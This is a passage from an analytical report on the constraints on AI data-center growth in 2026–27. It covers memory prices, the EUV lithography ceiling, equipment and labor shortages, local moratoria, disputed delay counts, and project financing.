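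### Memory prices and contracts

DRAM prices were still rising in late 2026, but more slowly. TrendForce, a research firm that sells memory-market data, forecast that contract prices would rise 13–18% in the third quarter (TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐* (2026)) and 10–15% in the fourth (Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026)). Together, these amount to a rise of 24–36% in half a year. For 2027, TrendForce expects rises of 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). On this forecast, prices would not fall in any quarter of 2027.

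Server DRAM remained short in the fourth quarter, which suggests that supply is not catching up even though price growth has slowed. Su (蘇, 2026) reported in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that some sellers could not charge the full market price because their long-term contracts set a price range. Average prices therefore rose less than they would have from the shortage alone. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, expected the shortage to worsen in 2027 as makers signed more such contracts.

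*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) also cites industry sources who said that supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30–50% over the next two to three quarters. This probably refers to the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts, since the makers are trying to expand their total output. Even large buyers now want such contracts. In November, EconoTimes relayed a Korean report that Apple was close to a multiyear DRAM deal with Samsung.

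Makers have usually set HBM prices once a year, so those prices stayed fixed while ordinary DRAM became more expensive. In the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of HBM brought in less revenue than a wafer of DDR5, the standard server memory, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook*. *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026) described Korean reports that SK Hynix was slowing its shift to HBM4 and making more ordinary DRAM. HBM was therefore scarce partly because its price was too low for makers to devote more wafers to it. A higher price should increase the supply of HBM, but the extra wafers would come from ordinary DRAM, which AI servers also need.

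HBM makers asked for much higher prices in talks about 2027. DIGITIMES reported a 2026 HBM4 price in the mid-$500s per stack, or about $15 per gigabyte for a 36 GB stack. The investment bank Cantor heard at an August trade show that SK Hynix had set its next HBM4 prices at $32 per gigabyte for Nvidia, $36 for Broadcom and $40 for AMD (Park (박), 2026, *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*). Nvidia's price would be slightly more than double the 2026 price. TrendForce similarly forecast that the average HBM price would rise 121% in 2027, while UBS expected a rise of about 79%.

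It is less clear how much of this is under contract. Cantor's contacts in the memory industry, who benefit if buyers think nothing is left, said that HBM for 2027 had sold out and that HBM4 prices were settled. A week later, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) described the 2027 talks as still unresolved.

These prices also affect how much capacity a given budget can buy. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory and flash storage will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. In March, Patel put memory's share at about a third. TrendForce also expects total spending to grow by 50% in 2027, which would imply a fall of about 9% in spending on everything other than memory, including buildings and logic chips. That fall is hard to reconcile with TSMC's expectation of even stronger demand, so the 68% is probably too high. Still,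 if memory takes anything like that share, projects held back by a memory shortage will appear to be held back by a lack of money.

Nvidia has responded by using less memory. In June, suppliers could meet only about 60% of its need for low-power DRAM, the type it puts beside its server processors, according to TrendForce's *HBM 2027 Contract Talks Stalled as Prices and Demand Surge* (2026). Nvidia reduced the amount in each server. It is also considering HBM stacks of eight dies instead of twelve for Rubin Ultra, the next version of its accelerator. The same number of dies would then fill 50% more stacks, but each gigabyte would cost 10–20% more (Park (박), 2026, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*). Samsung and SK Hynix aim to start shipping eight-die HBM4 to Nvidia in volume in the second quarter of 2027 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*).

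### The EUV ceiling

Patel expects cleanrooms to remain the main limit on chip production in 2026 and 2027. By 2028 or 2029, he thinks the limit will be extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Logic and DRAM fabs both need these machines in their cleanrooms. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and each costs $300–400 million.

The argument starts with the wafers needed for one gigawatt of Rubin chips: about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 from an older 5-nanometer process and 170,000 DRAM wafers. Each N3 wafer makes about 20 passes through an EUV machine.

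| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passes for N3 wafers | 55,000 × 20 | 1.1 million |
| Passes for all wafers | 1.1 million + about 0.9 million for 5-nanometer logic and DRAM | 2 million |
| Passes per machine per year | 75 an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% running time | About 590,000 |
| Machines per gigawatt per year | 2 million ÷ 590,000 | 3.4, which Patel rounds to 3.5 |

Patel gives the total of 2 million without a full breakdown. It implies about five passes per DRAM wafer.

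He estimates that chipmakers already have 250–300 of these machines. ASML can make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. That would bring the total to about 700 in 2030:

700 machines ÷ 3.5 per gigawatt = 200 GW of new chips a year

Phones and PCs would need some of that capacity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week, or 52 GW a year, which would take about a quarter of the machines. Patel thinks one company could do that, but that Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's companies could not all get as much as they want as well.

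ASML can't expand production of its EUV machines quickly because its suppliers are small and highly specialized. Each machine makes light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser, then focuses it with about 18 mirrors made of extremely thin layers. Patel guesses that Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, has fewer than a thousand people on this work. AI companies could easily pay much more for the machines, since those needed for a gigawatt cost only about $1.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for the finished data center. But training people and expanding suppliers takes time, and many suppliers don't expect AI to grow as fast as Patel does.

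Patel deliberately leaves out improvements to ASML's machines, although the company is trying to raise the power of their light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. Some hypothetical cases show how much the ceiling depends on his assumptions.

| Change to Patel's figures | Ceiling (GW of new chips a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| ASML makes 20 more machines a year from 2028 to 2030 | 217 |
| Machines delivered from 2026 on are 50% faster | 260 |
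| DRAM needs half as many passes | 250 |
| AI gets only half the machines | 100 |

Faster machines would raise the limit more than a modest increase in production would. For DRAM, that depends on 3D DRAM, a design that stacks memory cells vertically and makes more bits with each pass. Patel expects it at the end of the decade or early in the next, after fabs have replaced much of their equipment, so it will probably come too late to help much by 2030. TSMC does not plan to start using High-NA EUV, ASML's next generation of machines, until 2030.

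Improvements in chips are a bigger problem for the argument, because EUV machines limit the number of wafers, not the amount of computing. Patel himself says that Nvidia's Blackwell chips run some models about 20 times as fast as its older Hopper chips at a given response speed, although both use nearly the same manufacturing process. Most of the gain comes from better design and faster connections between chips. If designers keep making such gains, 200 GW of chips in 2030 will do far more work than 200 GW of Rubin chips.

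Chipmakers could also go back to 7-nanometer fabs, which can use older lithography machines instead of EUV. Dwarkesh Patel suggested this in the interview, noting that Nvidia's 7-nanometer A100 from 2020 has about a third of the computing speed of a recent chip at the same numerical precision. Dylan Patel thinks this understates the difference. Large models run across hundreds of chips, and data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip but at only about one terabyte a second between chips and a tenth of that between racks. Splitting the work over more, weaker chips therefore wastes much of their speed. He still accepts that companies may use the older fabs if they become desperate enough. Chips from these fabs would also need more electricity for the same work, so they would help only where power is plentiful.

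The arithmetic holds up well, but the ceiling is high compared with the limits set by other inputs. The 20 GW that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026 would take about 70 EUV machines at the Rubin rate, or a quarter of those already installed. At $50 billion per gigawatt, adding 200 GW a year would cost $10 trillion, about 13 times what the 14 largest data center operators are spending in 2026. Even at half that capacity, EUV would be the limit only if AI companies could raise several times as much money and find sites for all the chips.

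### Chips and powered sites in late 2026

The main objection to the chip argument is that its best evidence dates from early 2026, and that by the autumn chip supply had begun to exceed what the sites with power could run. Recent evidence on allocation, lead times and suppliers' plans can help check this.

TSMC said on its October earnings call that it had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supplies at American data centers, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript. It said the results were good and the cloud companies were well prepared. Even after allowing for power and customers' finances, it expected demand to exceed supply and supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (Park (박, 2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the gap between supply and demand was still large but he could not tell whether it would grow or shrink,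 according to Yicai's *台积电季度净利润创新高* (2026).

TSMC was speaking on the call as a seller, while chip stocks were falling. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reported that people in the supply chain heard the call as an assertion of TSMC's bargaining power. TSMC's spending is stronger evidence than its statements. It normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but it is building more N3 fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan and converting 5-nanometer equipment to N3. If powered sites were about to run out, TSMC would be left with fabs it couldn't fully use.

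The opening dates also indicate lead times. The Arizona fab should start production in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC decided to build one more fab in Tainan because customers wanted more than it had planned for, and that fab is due in the first half of 2028. A customer that needed extra N3 wafers in October 2026 might therefore have to wait until then, unless TSMC could get more out of its existing fabs or another customer gave up its place. But this investment mostly reflects what TSMC expects for 2027 and later, so it doesn't rule out a temporary surplus of chips in late 2026.

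Nvidia's memory changes are stronger evidence of a shortage. Cantor's contacts said that Nvidia chose the smaller HBM stacks to keep shipments at about 15 million GPUs. Nvidia would have little reason to weaken a product to make more of it if customers had nowhere to put the chips. But the change also lowers costs, so a shortage is not the only possible explanation. Nvidia's reported plan to raise server prices by more than 15% in early 2027 (TrendForce, 2026, citing Bloomberg) is also ambiguous, because the increase might just cover the cost of memory.

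Firm orders don't prove that the sites will be ready. Accelerators that TSMC starts in late 2026 will reach data centers in 2027, and a customer who fears a shortage may order more than it can power. Unsold chips would be clearer evidence of a surplus. In January 2026, Nvidia held finished goods valued at $8.8 billion at cost. Epoch AI treated these mostly as chips about to ship, though some were on hold pending permission to ship to China. The figure would not include chips that customers have bought but cannot yet switch on.

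By a rough count, chips and powered sites may be close to balance. In the March interview, Dwarkesh Patel used a round figure of 150,000 N3 wafers a month. TSMC's third-quarter revenue implies about 218,000, if wafers cost $20,000 each and made up the same share of revenue as in late 2025. If 86% of the wafers go to AI, as Chiam and colleagues forecast for 2027, these two estimates would allow 28–41 GW of Rubin chips a year worldwide. The United States would get about 15–23 GW of that if its share is 55%, Morgan Stanley's figure. By comparison, SemiAnalysis expected 21 GW of new American data centers in 2026.

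The count leaves out the N3 fabs due to open in 2027 and accelerators made on older processes, both of which would add chips. It also assumes enough HBM for all of them. Its range is too wide to tell whether chips or powered halls are scarcer, but it doesn't suggest a large surplus of either. If the two supplies are this close, a delay to a few large campuses could leave chips in storage, and a bad quarter for HBM production could leave powered halls empty.

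## Construction: equipment, labor, permits and the dispute over delays

Construction can delay a data center even when chips and electricity are available, because builders may lack equipment, skilled workers or permits from local authorities. Construction is hard to separate from power, since much of the work on a site goes into receiving electricity and distributing it to the servers.

### Electrical and cooling equipment

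Power lines run at high voltage because that keeps the current low, and current is what heats the wires. For the three-phase power that large sites use, the rule is roughly:

current = power ÷ (1.73 × voltage)

A 100 MW building draws about 420 amps at 138,000 volts. At 480 volts it would draw about 120,000 amps, which would produce more than 80,000 times as much heat in the same wire. Servers need low voltage, so the site steps the voltage down in stages. A large transformer at the substation reduces it to tens of thousands of volts, and smaller ones beside each hall reduce it to a few hundred. A basic transformer has two coils of wire around an iron core, and the ratio of their turns sets the ratio of the voltages. In large transformers, a part called a tap changer adjusts that ratio to keep the output voltage steady when the grid's voltage drifts.

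Switchgear, the breakers and switches between the transformers and the halls, cuts off a faulty circuit before the fault spreads and lets engineers isolate one section to work on it. Nobody can safely turn on a building without switchgear. Cooling equipment also limits capacity, because nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves as heat. A hall with enough chillers for 25 MW can run only about 25 MW of computers, even if its cables can carry 50 MW.

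The waits in the table come from *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), except the step-up transformer figure, which comes from Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*.

| Equipment | Wait in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Most critical electrical equipment | More than a year |
| Main product lines of GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric | 3–4 years |
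| Step-up transformers, which raise a power plant's output to line voltage | More than 3 years on average |
| Tap-changer bushings, the insulated conductors that serve a large transformer's tap changer | 3–5 years |

A bushing is a small part, but a manufacturer cannot ship the transformer without it. Knuhtsen and colleagues say waits have stabilized somewhat over the past year. They also expect one kind of cooling equipment to become the next big bottleneck, but they name it only to paying clients.

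Manufacturers need two to three years to expand production. Hitachi Energy announced a new plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025, and it should open in 2028. Some American builders buy from Chinese manufacturers, usually without saying so. Knuhtsen and colleagues think xAI probably uses transformers and breakers from one of them, Sieyuan.

Hyperscalers now reserve transformers and switchgear while they are still planning a site, so that the equipment can arrive before the grid connection is ready. A developer that generates power on site to open within two years doesn't have that much lead time, so it needs a place in the manufacturer's queue that it or someone else paid for long before.

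Buyers reserve places in manufacturers' queues by paying in advance, and a deposit of 10–15% is now standard for on-site power systems. A shortage of equipment can therefore delay a small developer while a hyperscaler in the same county has transformers in storage. When a project fails, the manufacturer gives its place to the next buyer. If equipment is what limits the industry, canceling a campus may therefore reduce total computing capacity very little.

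### How one late part idles a building

If a building depends on 20 deliveries, each with an independent 95% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all of them arrive on time is about 36% (0.95^20). One missing set of switchgear can idle a 100 MW building that cost about $1.4 billion without chips, at Epoch AI's estimate of $14 billion per gigawatt. Each month of waiting costs $80–110 million in rent. Developers limit the loss by opening a building in parts, each with its own chillers and transformers.

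In March 2025, DataOne, the builder of the neocloud Nebius's 300 MW campus in New Jersey, planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months by using prefabricated parts. DataOne had never built a data center in the United States.

| Date | Promised in March 2025 | Delivered, as estimated by SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 25 MW | None |
| September 2025 | 50 MW | None |
| October 2025 | No new target | 25 MW |
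| December 2025 | 100 MW | About 25 MW |
| January or February 2026 | No new target | 50 MW |

Late deliveries from a few suppliers caused two months of the delay. The shell went up very fast, but installing and testing the mechanical and electrical systems took much longer than DataOne had planned. In September an executive said the 50 MW building was about to be finished, but satellite images from mid-December show workers still installing the chillers for its second half. Until those chillers were running, 25 MW of the building's capacity could not be used, at a cost of perhaps $20–27 million a month in rent. Knuhtsen and colleagues still call 10 or 11 months very fast by the industry's standards, which means that much of the delay came from promising too short a schedule.

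Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner moving into AI, had a longer list of problems at Denton, Texas. It was preparing the campus for CoreWeave, another neocloud, and had planned to start handing over capacity by mid-2025. It then decided to add 70 MW, which led to permitting problems. Changes to Nvidia's GB200 system forced it to redesign parts of the site. In the summer it blamed delays on weather and construction, and Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that a transformer also exploded. Images from October 2025 showed several buildings without chillers, which made it clear that Core Scientific would miss its year-end target of 250 MW for CoreWeave.

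A survey of late projects would put Denton under "construction", although one of the causes was a change in the chips.

### Electricians and other workers

Goldman Sachs estimated in late 2026 that construction employment tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above trend (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026). Bryant reported in October that top electricians were earning $750,000 a year. At Abilene, companies paid inflated wages and provided housing on site.

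Evidence of an actual shortage is older or less precise. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 63% of data center respondents called the shortage of skilled labor their top challenge. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), published in May, lists labor and supply-chain shortages as the most common causes of delay. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026), published in September, reported that shortages of skilled workers and equipment were threatening even projects backed by big technology companies.

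High pay shows that workers are scarce, but not that labor is what limits construction. Suppose a 1 GW campus needed 1,000 electricians for a year and paid each of them $750,000. The total would be $750 million, which is 1.5% of the campus's $50 billion cost and less than one month's rent. An owner would pay that to open a month sooner, even if a shortage of electricians were only one of several possible causes of delay. Pay can also rise because builders hire workers away from each other, which speeds up one campus and slows down another.

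The 319,000 jobs are also ambiguous, because they don't show which kinds of workers builders are finding. If the country had run out of construction workers, wages would rise while employment stayed flat. Employment has grown a lot, so builders are finding people, but the total doesn't show how many are electricians or pipefitters, and laborers can't do specialized work such as connecting switchgear. An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so for now the industry mostly has to attract trained people from other places and other kinds of building.

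Builders' efforts to get around the shortage are better evidence that labor matters. Many, including companies that had paid for workers' housing at Abilene, now order prefabricated sections with much of the wiring and piping already installed. This moves skilled work from the site to a factory, where a smaller crew can repeat the same job. Prefabrication also saves time in other ways, so companies might have adopted it even without a shortage.

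Labor seems more likely to limit construction in 2027 than in 2026. Goldman Sachs forecasts 13.6 GW of new American capacity in 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027. If the labor needed per gigawatt stayed the same, the 2027 buildings would require about 2.7 times as much labor as the 2026 ones. Some of that work has already been done, and prefabrication will reduce the rest, but the number of trained electricians can't grow nearly that fast. In a more optimistic Goldman Sachs case, heavy spending cuts construction time from the usual 18 to 24 months to as little as a year.

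### Permits and local opposition

Where a county's zoning allows data centers "by right", officials check the plans against the rules and no elected body votes. Elsewhere a developer must ask the elected board for a special exception or a rezoning, which changes what an owner may build on the land, and the board can refuse either. A moratorium freezes applications or permits for a fixed period, usually so that officials can rewrite the rules.

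Most refusals have stopped early-stage proposals. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had filed moratorium bills, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found little data-center development in the places that acted. Maine, where the governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned. The four Indiana counties that enacted moratoria had no data centers. In July, the board of Prince William County, Virginia, unanimously refused to change its land-use plan for a campus of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026). The project needed that change before it could go much further, so the vote removed no capacity that was about to open.

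Amazon's plan for a former George Washington University campus in Ashburn, in neighboring Loudoun County, was more serious because the company could certainly have paid for it. Amazon dropped the plan in October after residents and elected officials fought it (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*). But the company had not started building there and can use the money elsewhere.

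Opposition has less often held up a funded project after work had begun. Project Jupiter in New Mexico is the largest example. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) reports that Google stopped work on two data centers in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review, and that permitting delays have put a Microsoft project in Michigan in doubt. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opposition rarely ends a well-funded project but can add months to each permit. Developers often withdraw before a vote they expect to lose, then file a new design or move to a friendlier county.

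Moratoria have since reached more important places than those reviewed in June. In July 2026, New York's governor ordered the first statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centers, and Hillsboro, a technology hub outside Portland, became the first city in Oregon to adopt one, according to S&P Global. In September, Prince William County ended automatic approvals for data centers (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*).

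Loudoun County followed in November. Its 245 data centers, operating or under construction, should provide $1.3 billion, or 40%, of the county's revenue in the 2027 budget. The county's board voted 7 to 1, with one abstention, to stop accepting applications for new data centers and electrical substations for 12 months, according to ServerNews. *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (Cornfield, 2026) also reports the vote. The board backdated the pause to September 15, so it should end in September 2027, but officials will then need several more months to work through the backlog. During the pause, they plan to finish new rules on siting, substations, noise and on-site power, which are due in 2027, according to w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds*.

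The vote leaves a lot of capacity unaffected. When Loudoun County ended by-right approval in March 2025, builders already had 46 million square feet under construction or with a building permit, and the board voted 5 to 4 to judge most pending applications under the old rules, Data Center Dynamics reported. In September 2026 the board considered removing that protection from 23 projects but postponed the vote (Fitzgerald and Yurrita, *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*, 2026). Ending the protection would probably affect deliveries over the next few years more than the moratorium would, because those projects are further along.

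The one-year pause may not delay new data centers much. A 100 MW grid connection in Northern Virginia takes seven years, so a developer that can keep its place in the utility's queue loses no time as long as the building is still finished before the power arrives. But the pause will lengthen the wait for power if it delays substations, which existing buildings may need too. Of the 33 applications pending in the county in November, 23 included a substation.

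A vote two weeks earlier shows how closely land use and power are connected. Vantage Data Centers was running a campus in Sterling on gas turbines around the clock because Dominion Energy, the utility, could not supply it until 2040. Residents complained about the noise for months. Dominion then agreed to supply the campus in about two years, and the board voted 6 to 3 to approve a substation Dominion wanted, according to All Virginia News' *Loudoun supervisors approve Dominion Golden Substation 6-3 after deal* (2026). The delay was not purely an engineering problem, since negotiation shortened it by about 12 years. Dominion had attributed the delay to a backlog of demand, so some other customer may now wait longer.

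### Were half of 2026's data centers late?

In early 2026, Sightline Climate, a company that sells data on energy projects, predicted that 30–50% of the world's data center capacity due that year would not open by year-end. Sightline Climate (2026) tracked 777 planned data centers, each larger than 50 MW and announced since 2024. About 140 of them, with 16 GW of capacity, were due in 2026. Builders had started on about 5 GW, and the other 11 GW had only been announced.

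On April 1 Bloomberg published a U.S. version of the count, with about 12 GW due and 5 GW under construction. Within days, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, other outlets were reporting that developers had canceled half of the country's data centers. Sightline had not found that. It was tracking nine canceled projects when Axios first reported the prediction, and it expected 2026 to be a record year for new capacity.

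Later reports repeated Sightline's count under the company's new name, which gave the impression that other researchers had confirmed it. Sightline renamed itself Currence in June, as its founders, Zou and Taylor, announced in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributed the same 777 projects, 16 GW and 5 GW to Currence. By then, the figures were at least four months old.

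In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing database, replied to the claim that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction. They also said that most of the supposedly late capacity had never had a realistic 2026 date. One company announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. Another promised the first phase of a 400 MW campus for early 2026 while it was still looking for a customer. SemiAnalysis either expects such projects in 2028 or later or doesn't count them.

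SemiAnalysis' main evidence was that its own forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had hardly changed over six months. The forecast moved by about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build for themselves and by less than 5% for those they lease from developers.

Sightline's count of construction seems incomplete. It found that 11 of the 16 GW, or 69%, had not started. Because building takes 12 to 18 months, nearly all of those 11 GW should have missed the deadline, yet Sightline predicted that only 30–50% of the 16 GW would. It also counted nearly 6 GW opening worldwide in 2025, whereas Goldman Sachs counted 8.5 GW in the United States alone. Some of the difference must arise because Sightline left out smaller data centers and any project announced before 2024. Those older projects are the most likely to be nearly finished in 2026, so omitting them makes the industry look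 further behind schedule than it is.

The reply also has a weakness, because a forecast that doesn't change may still be wrong. SemiAnalysis had already discounted developers' promises before the six months began, so half of the announced projects could be late without changing its forecast. A late campus may also not show up in the totals if another opens early. As proof of accuracy, Knuhtsen and colleagues cite their prediction that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW in operation by the end of 2026, but they compare it with CoreWeave's own guidance, and nobody could know the actual result in June.

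Much of the dispute comes from counting different things:

| Source | Capacity or projects counted | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, early 2026 | World, over 50 MW, announced since 2024 | Unlikely to open by the end of 2026 | 30–50% |
| Bloomberg, April | US capacity due in 2026, from Sightline | Under construction | 5 of 12 GW |
| Goldman Sachs, May | US data centers with scheduled dates | Expected to open on time | 60% over one year, 50% over two |
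| Zou and Taylor, June | All announced US capacity | Never built | About half |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues, June | North American capacity that SemiAnalysis expects | Change in the forecast over six months | About 1% self-built, under 5% leased |
| Currence, October | Large projects announced for 2026 | Not yet started | Half |

The prediction that half of announced capacity will never be built has no deadline, so it has little bearing on what opens in 2026. Currence also sells a service that scores whether projects are real, which gives it a reason to stress how many aren't real.

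The investment bank Jefferies found that builders had started on only half of the American data centers due to open in 2026, ServerNews reported in June.

Goldman Sachs' estimate is probably the best guide to how often data centers normally open late. It uses facility-level data from the research company Aterio on permits, announcements and satellite images. In the past, 72% of data centers scheduled to open within the next four quarters opened on time. Latitude Media reported that Sightline found a similar share of late projects in 2025, 26% of about 110. So about a quarter of projects run late in an ordinary year, and Goldman Sachs expects that share to rise to 40%.

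Annual capacity additions can grow quickly even when many projects are delayed. Developers opened 2.2 GW in the first quarter of 2026, and Goldman Sachs forecast another 11.5 GW for the rest of the year after allowing for delays. If that 11.5 GW is 60% of what developers had scheduled, they had scheduled about 19 GW, and about 8 GW would miss its scheduled date. Additions in 2026 would still exceed those in 2025 by about 60%.

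More projects might be late partly because companies that have never built a data center are responsible for almost half of the planned American capacity, according to BloombergNEF figures reported by Bryant. One of them, SB Energy, is backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank and has contracts for 8.8 GW, much of it for OpenAI. Only a fraction of that is under construction, and the company has no data center in operation. BloombergNEF nonetheless raised its forecast for American data centers in 2035 by 83%, to 194 GW, because developers kept adding projects. Mark Daly, who co-wrote the forecast, told Latitude Media that the United States is a very hard place to build now and mentioned growing competition for labor.

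### What delay counts can show about cause

Settling the dispute would require checking which of the projects listed on January 1 as due in 2026 were running on December 31. That can't be done until the year ends. The closest evidence is Currence's finding, which Bryant reported on October 8, that half of the large projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground. Those projects will be late, because a large data center can't be built in under three months. But the finding is based on the number of projects, not their gigawatts, and it covers announcements, the part of the market that SemiAnalysis never expected to open.

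Total new capacity will be easier to check, and forecasts for it differ widely. Cutting Bloomberg's 12 GW by 30–50% leaves 6–8 GW for the United States in 2026. Goldman Sachs forecasts almost 14 GW, and SemiAnalysis has forecast 21 GW. The first quarter added 2.2 GW, so Goldman Sachs' forecast requires an average of 3.8 GW in each remaining quarter and SemiAnalysis' requires 6.3 GW. The three sources define capacity differently, so a result in the middle might be largely inconclusive. A total above 12 GW would at least rule out the idea that half of the year's real construction had stopped.

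Even a perfect count of late projects would reveal little about what made them late. Suppose a building's transformers arrive six months late, its air permit five months late and its chillers two months late. The building opens six months late, and its owner blames the transformers. But getting the transformers on time would have saved only one month, because the permit would still have delayed the opening by five. The useful figure is how much time each fix would save on its own, which no public count records. According to Latitude Media, a quarter of the 140 projects due in 2026 had not even disclosed how they would get power.

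A count also gives every delay the same weight. A 1 GW campus that opens three months late loses a quarter of a gigawatt-year of computing, and one that opens two years late loses eight times as much. Owners also sometimes slow construction on purpose. If the chips won't arrive until spring, an owner has no reason to pay overtime to finish the building in the fall, so the chip shortage causes the construction delay.

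The vacancy rate is more informative. In the first half of 2026, only 1.4% of the 10.9 GW in the main American markets was vacant, according to figures from the property broker CBRE (Vincent, 2026). That is about 150 MW, less than a single large campus. Far more space would have been vacant if customers were scarce. Chips could still have been scarce, because a tenant can rent a hall long before it has equipment to install.

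## The case that capital is the limit

Tenants have taken nearly all the finished data-center space in the main American markets, but a developer needs money long before a tenant moves in. Capital is the limit when a project has power, chips and a willing customer but stalls because nobody will fund it on terms the developer can afford. If the developer accepts a high interest rate and builds anyway, the financing raises the cost of compute but doesn't reduce the amount delivered.

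A bond sale in September 2026 helps show how high borrowing costs can go before investors refuse to lend. An affiliate of the investment firm Blue Owl Capital sold $1.1 billion of five-year bonds to pay for a 76 MW data center near Richmond, Virginia. CoreWeave has leased the whole site for 15 years for $2.94 billion, or an average of $196 million a year, according to Wallstreetcn. The bonds, which have to be repaid from that rent, yielded 9.25%, about 2.7 percentage points more than other debt with the same credit rating.

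Suppose the owner could borrow the $1.1 billion for the full 15 years and repay it in equal yearly amounts. With an interest rate r, it would owe:

yearly payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−15)

| Interest rate | Yearly payment | Share of the average rent |
|---|---|---|
| 6.55% (average for the same credit rating) | $117 million | 60% |
| 9.25% (the actual yield) | $138 million | 71% |
| 12% | $162 million | 82% |
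| 16% | $197 million | 101% |

At 9.25% interest, the owner pays about $21 million a year more than an average borrower with its rating, and the project can still make money. At 16%, the entire rent would go to the lenders, so the owner would have no reason to build. The bonds fall due in 2031, three or four years after the site opens, and the owner will have to refinance them at whatever rate lenders then demand.

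### Cash flow and leases

Hyperscalers pay for data centers mostly with cash from their other businesses. Free cash flow is what remains of that cash after capital spending. Arnold estimates the 14 largest operators' 2026 spending at nearly $750 billion, about $300 billion more than in 2025. That increase reduces their combined free cash flow unless their businesses also bring in $300 billion more. The forecast that Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel discussed in March puts spending by four of them, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, at about $600 billion. S&P Global Ratings expects AI infrastructure investment by the largest hyperscalers to exceed $1.3 trillion by 2027, according to Reuters' *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026).

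Much of this money earns nothing yet. AI companies hold nearly $350 billion of assets that they have not put into service, according to Wallstreetcn's account of Bryant's October column. A hyperscaler that runs short of cash can sell bonds and repay them from its whole business, including advertising or online shopping, so its lenders don't have to judge whether a particular campus will open on time.

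A developer without such a business usually sets up a separate company to own a single site. This company signs a long lease with a tenant, borrows against the future rent and uses the loan to pay the builders. Under a triple-net lease, the tenant also pays taxes, insurance and maintenance, which leaves nearly all the rent for the lenders and the owner. SB Energy, the SoftBank-backed developer, used this method in May 2026 to fund a 50 MW data center in Austin, according to Milbank (2026), a law firm that worked on the deal.

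The site company's only income is the tenant's rent, so the lenders depend on that rent for repayment. If the tenant fails, the lenders can take the building and look for a new tenant. But an AI company is most likely to fail when demand for AI computing is weak, which is also when a replacement is hardest to find, so the loan is only about as safe as the tenant. S&P rated the Richmond bonds BB-, three steps below investment grade, and named the dependence on a single speculative-grade tenant as a key risk.

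Lenders charge for this risk roughly as follows:

extra yield = extra chance of default each year × share of the loan lost in a default

If buyers of the Richmond bonds expected to lose 60% in a default, the additional 2.7 points would compensate them for a yearly chance of default that is 4.5 percentage points higher. The same building would be cheaper to finance with Microsoft as the tenant, even though the power supply and construction schedule would be identical. Lenders who doubt a tenant's ability to pay can also lend less, or insist that a stronger company guarantee the rent.

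The lease covers only part of the cost of running compute. The Richmond loan, at $14.5 million per megawatt, is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of a building without chips. CoreWeave still needs money for the chips, and its lenders have to consider CoreWeave's own customers. Microsoft provided about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO* (Li [李], 2026).

### OpenAI's four months without credit

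OpenAI's experience in the winter of 2025–26 was close to a test of what happens when a shortage of capital ends. In 2025 it signed contracts for far more compute than it could pay for. Patel says investors then sold shares in Oracle and CoreWeave because they doubted OpenAI would pay the two companies. He says "everyone" turned OpenAI down for about four months, until it raised $110 billion.

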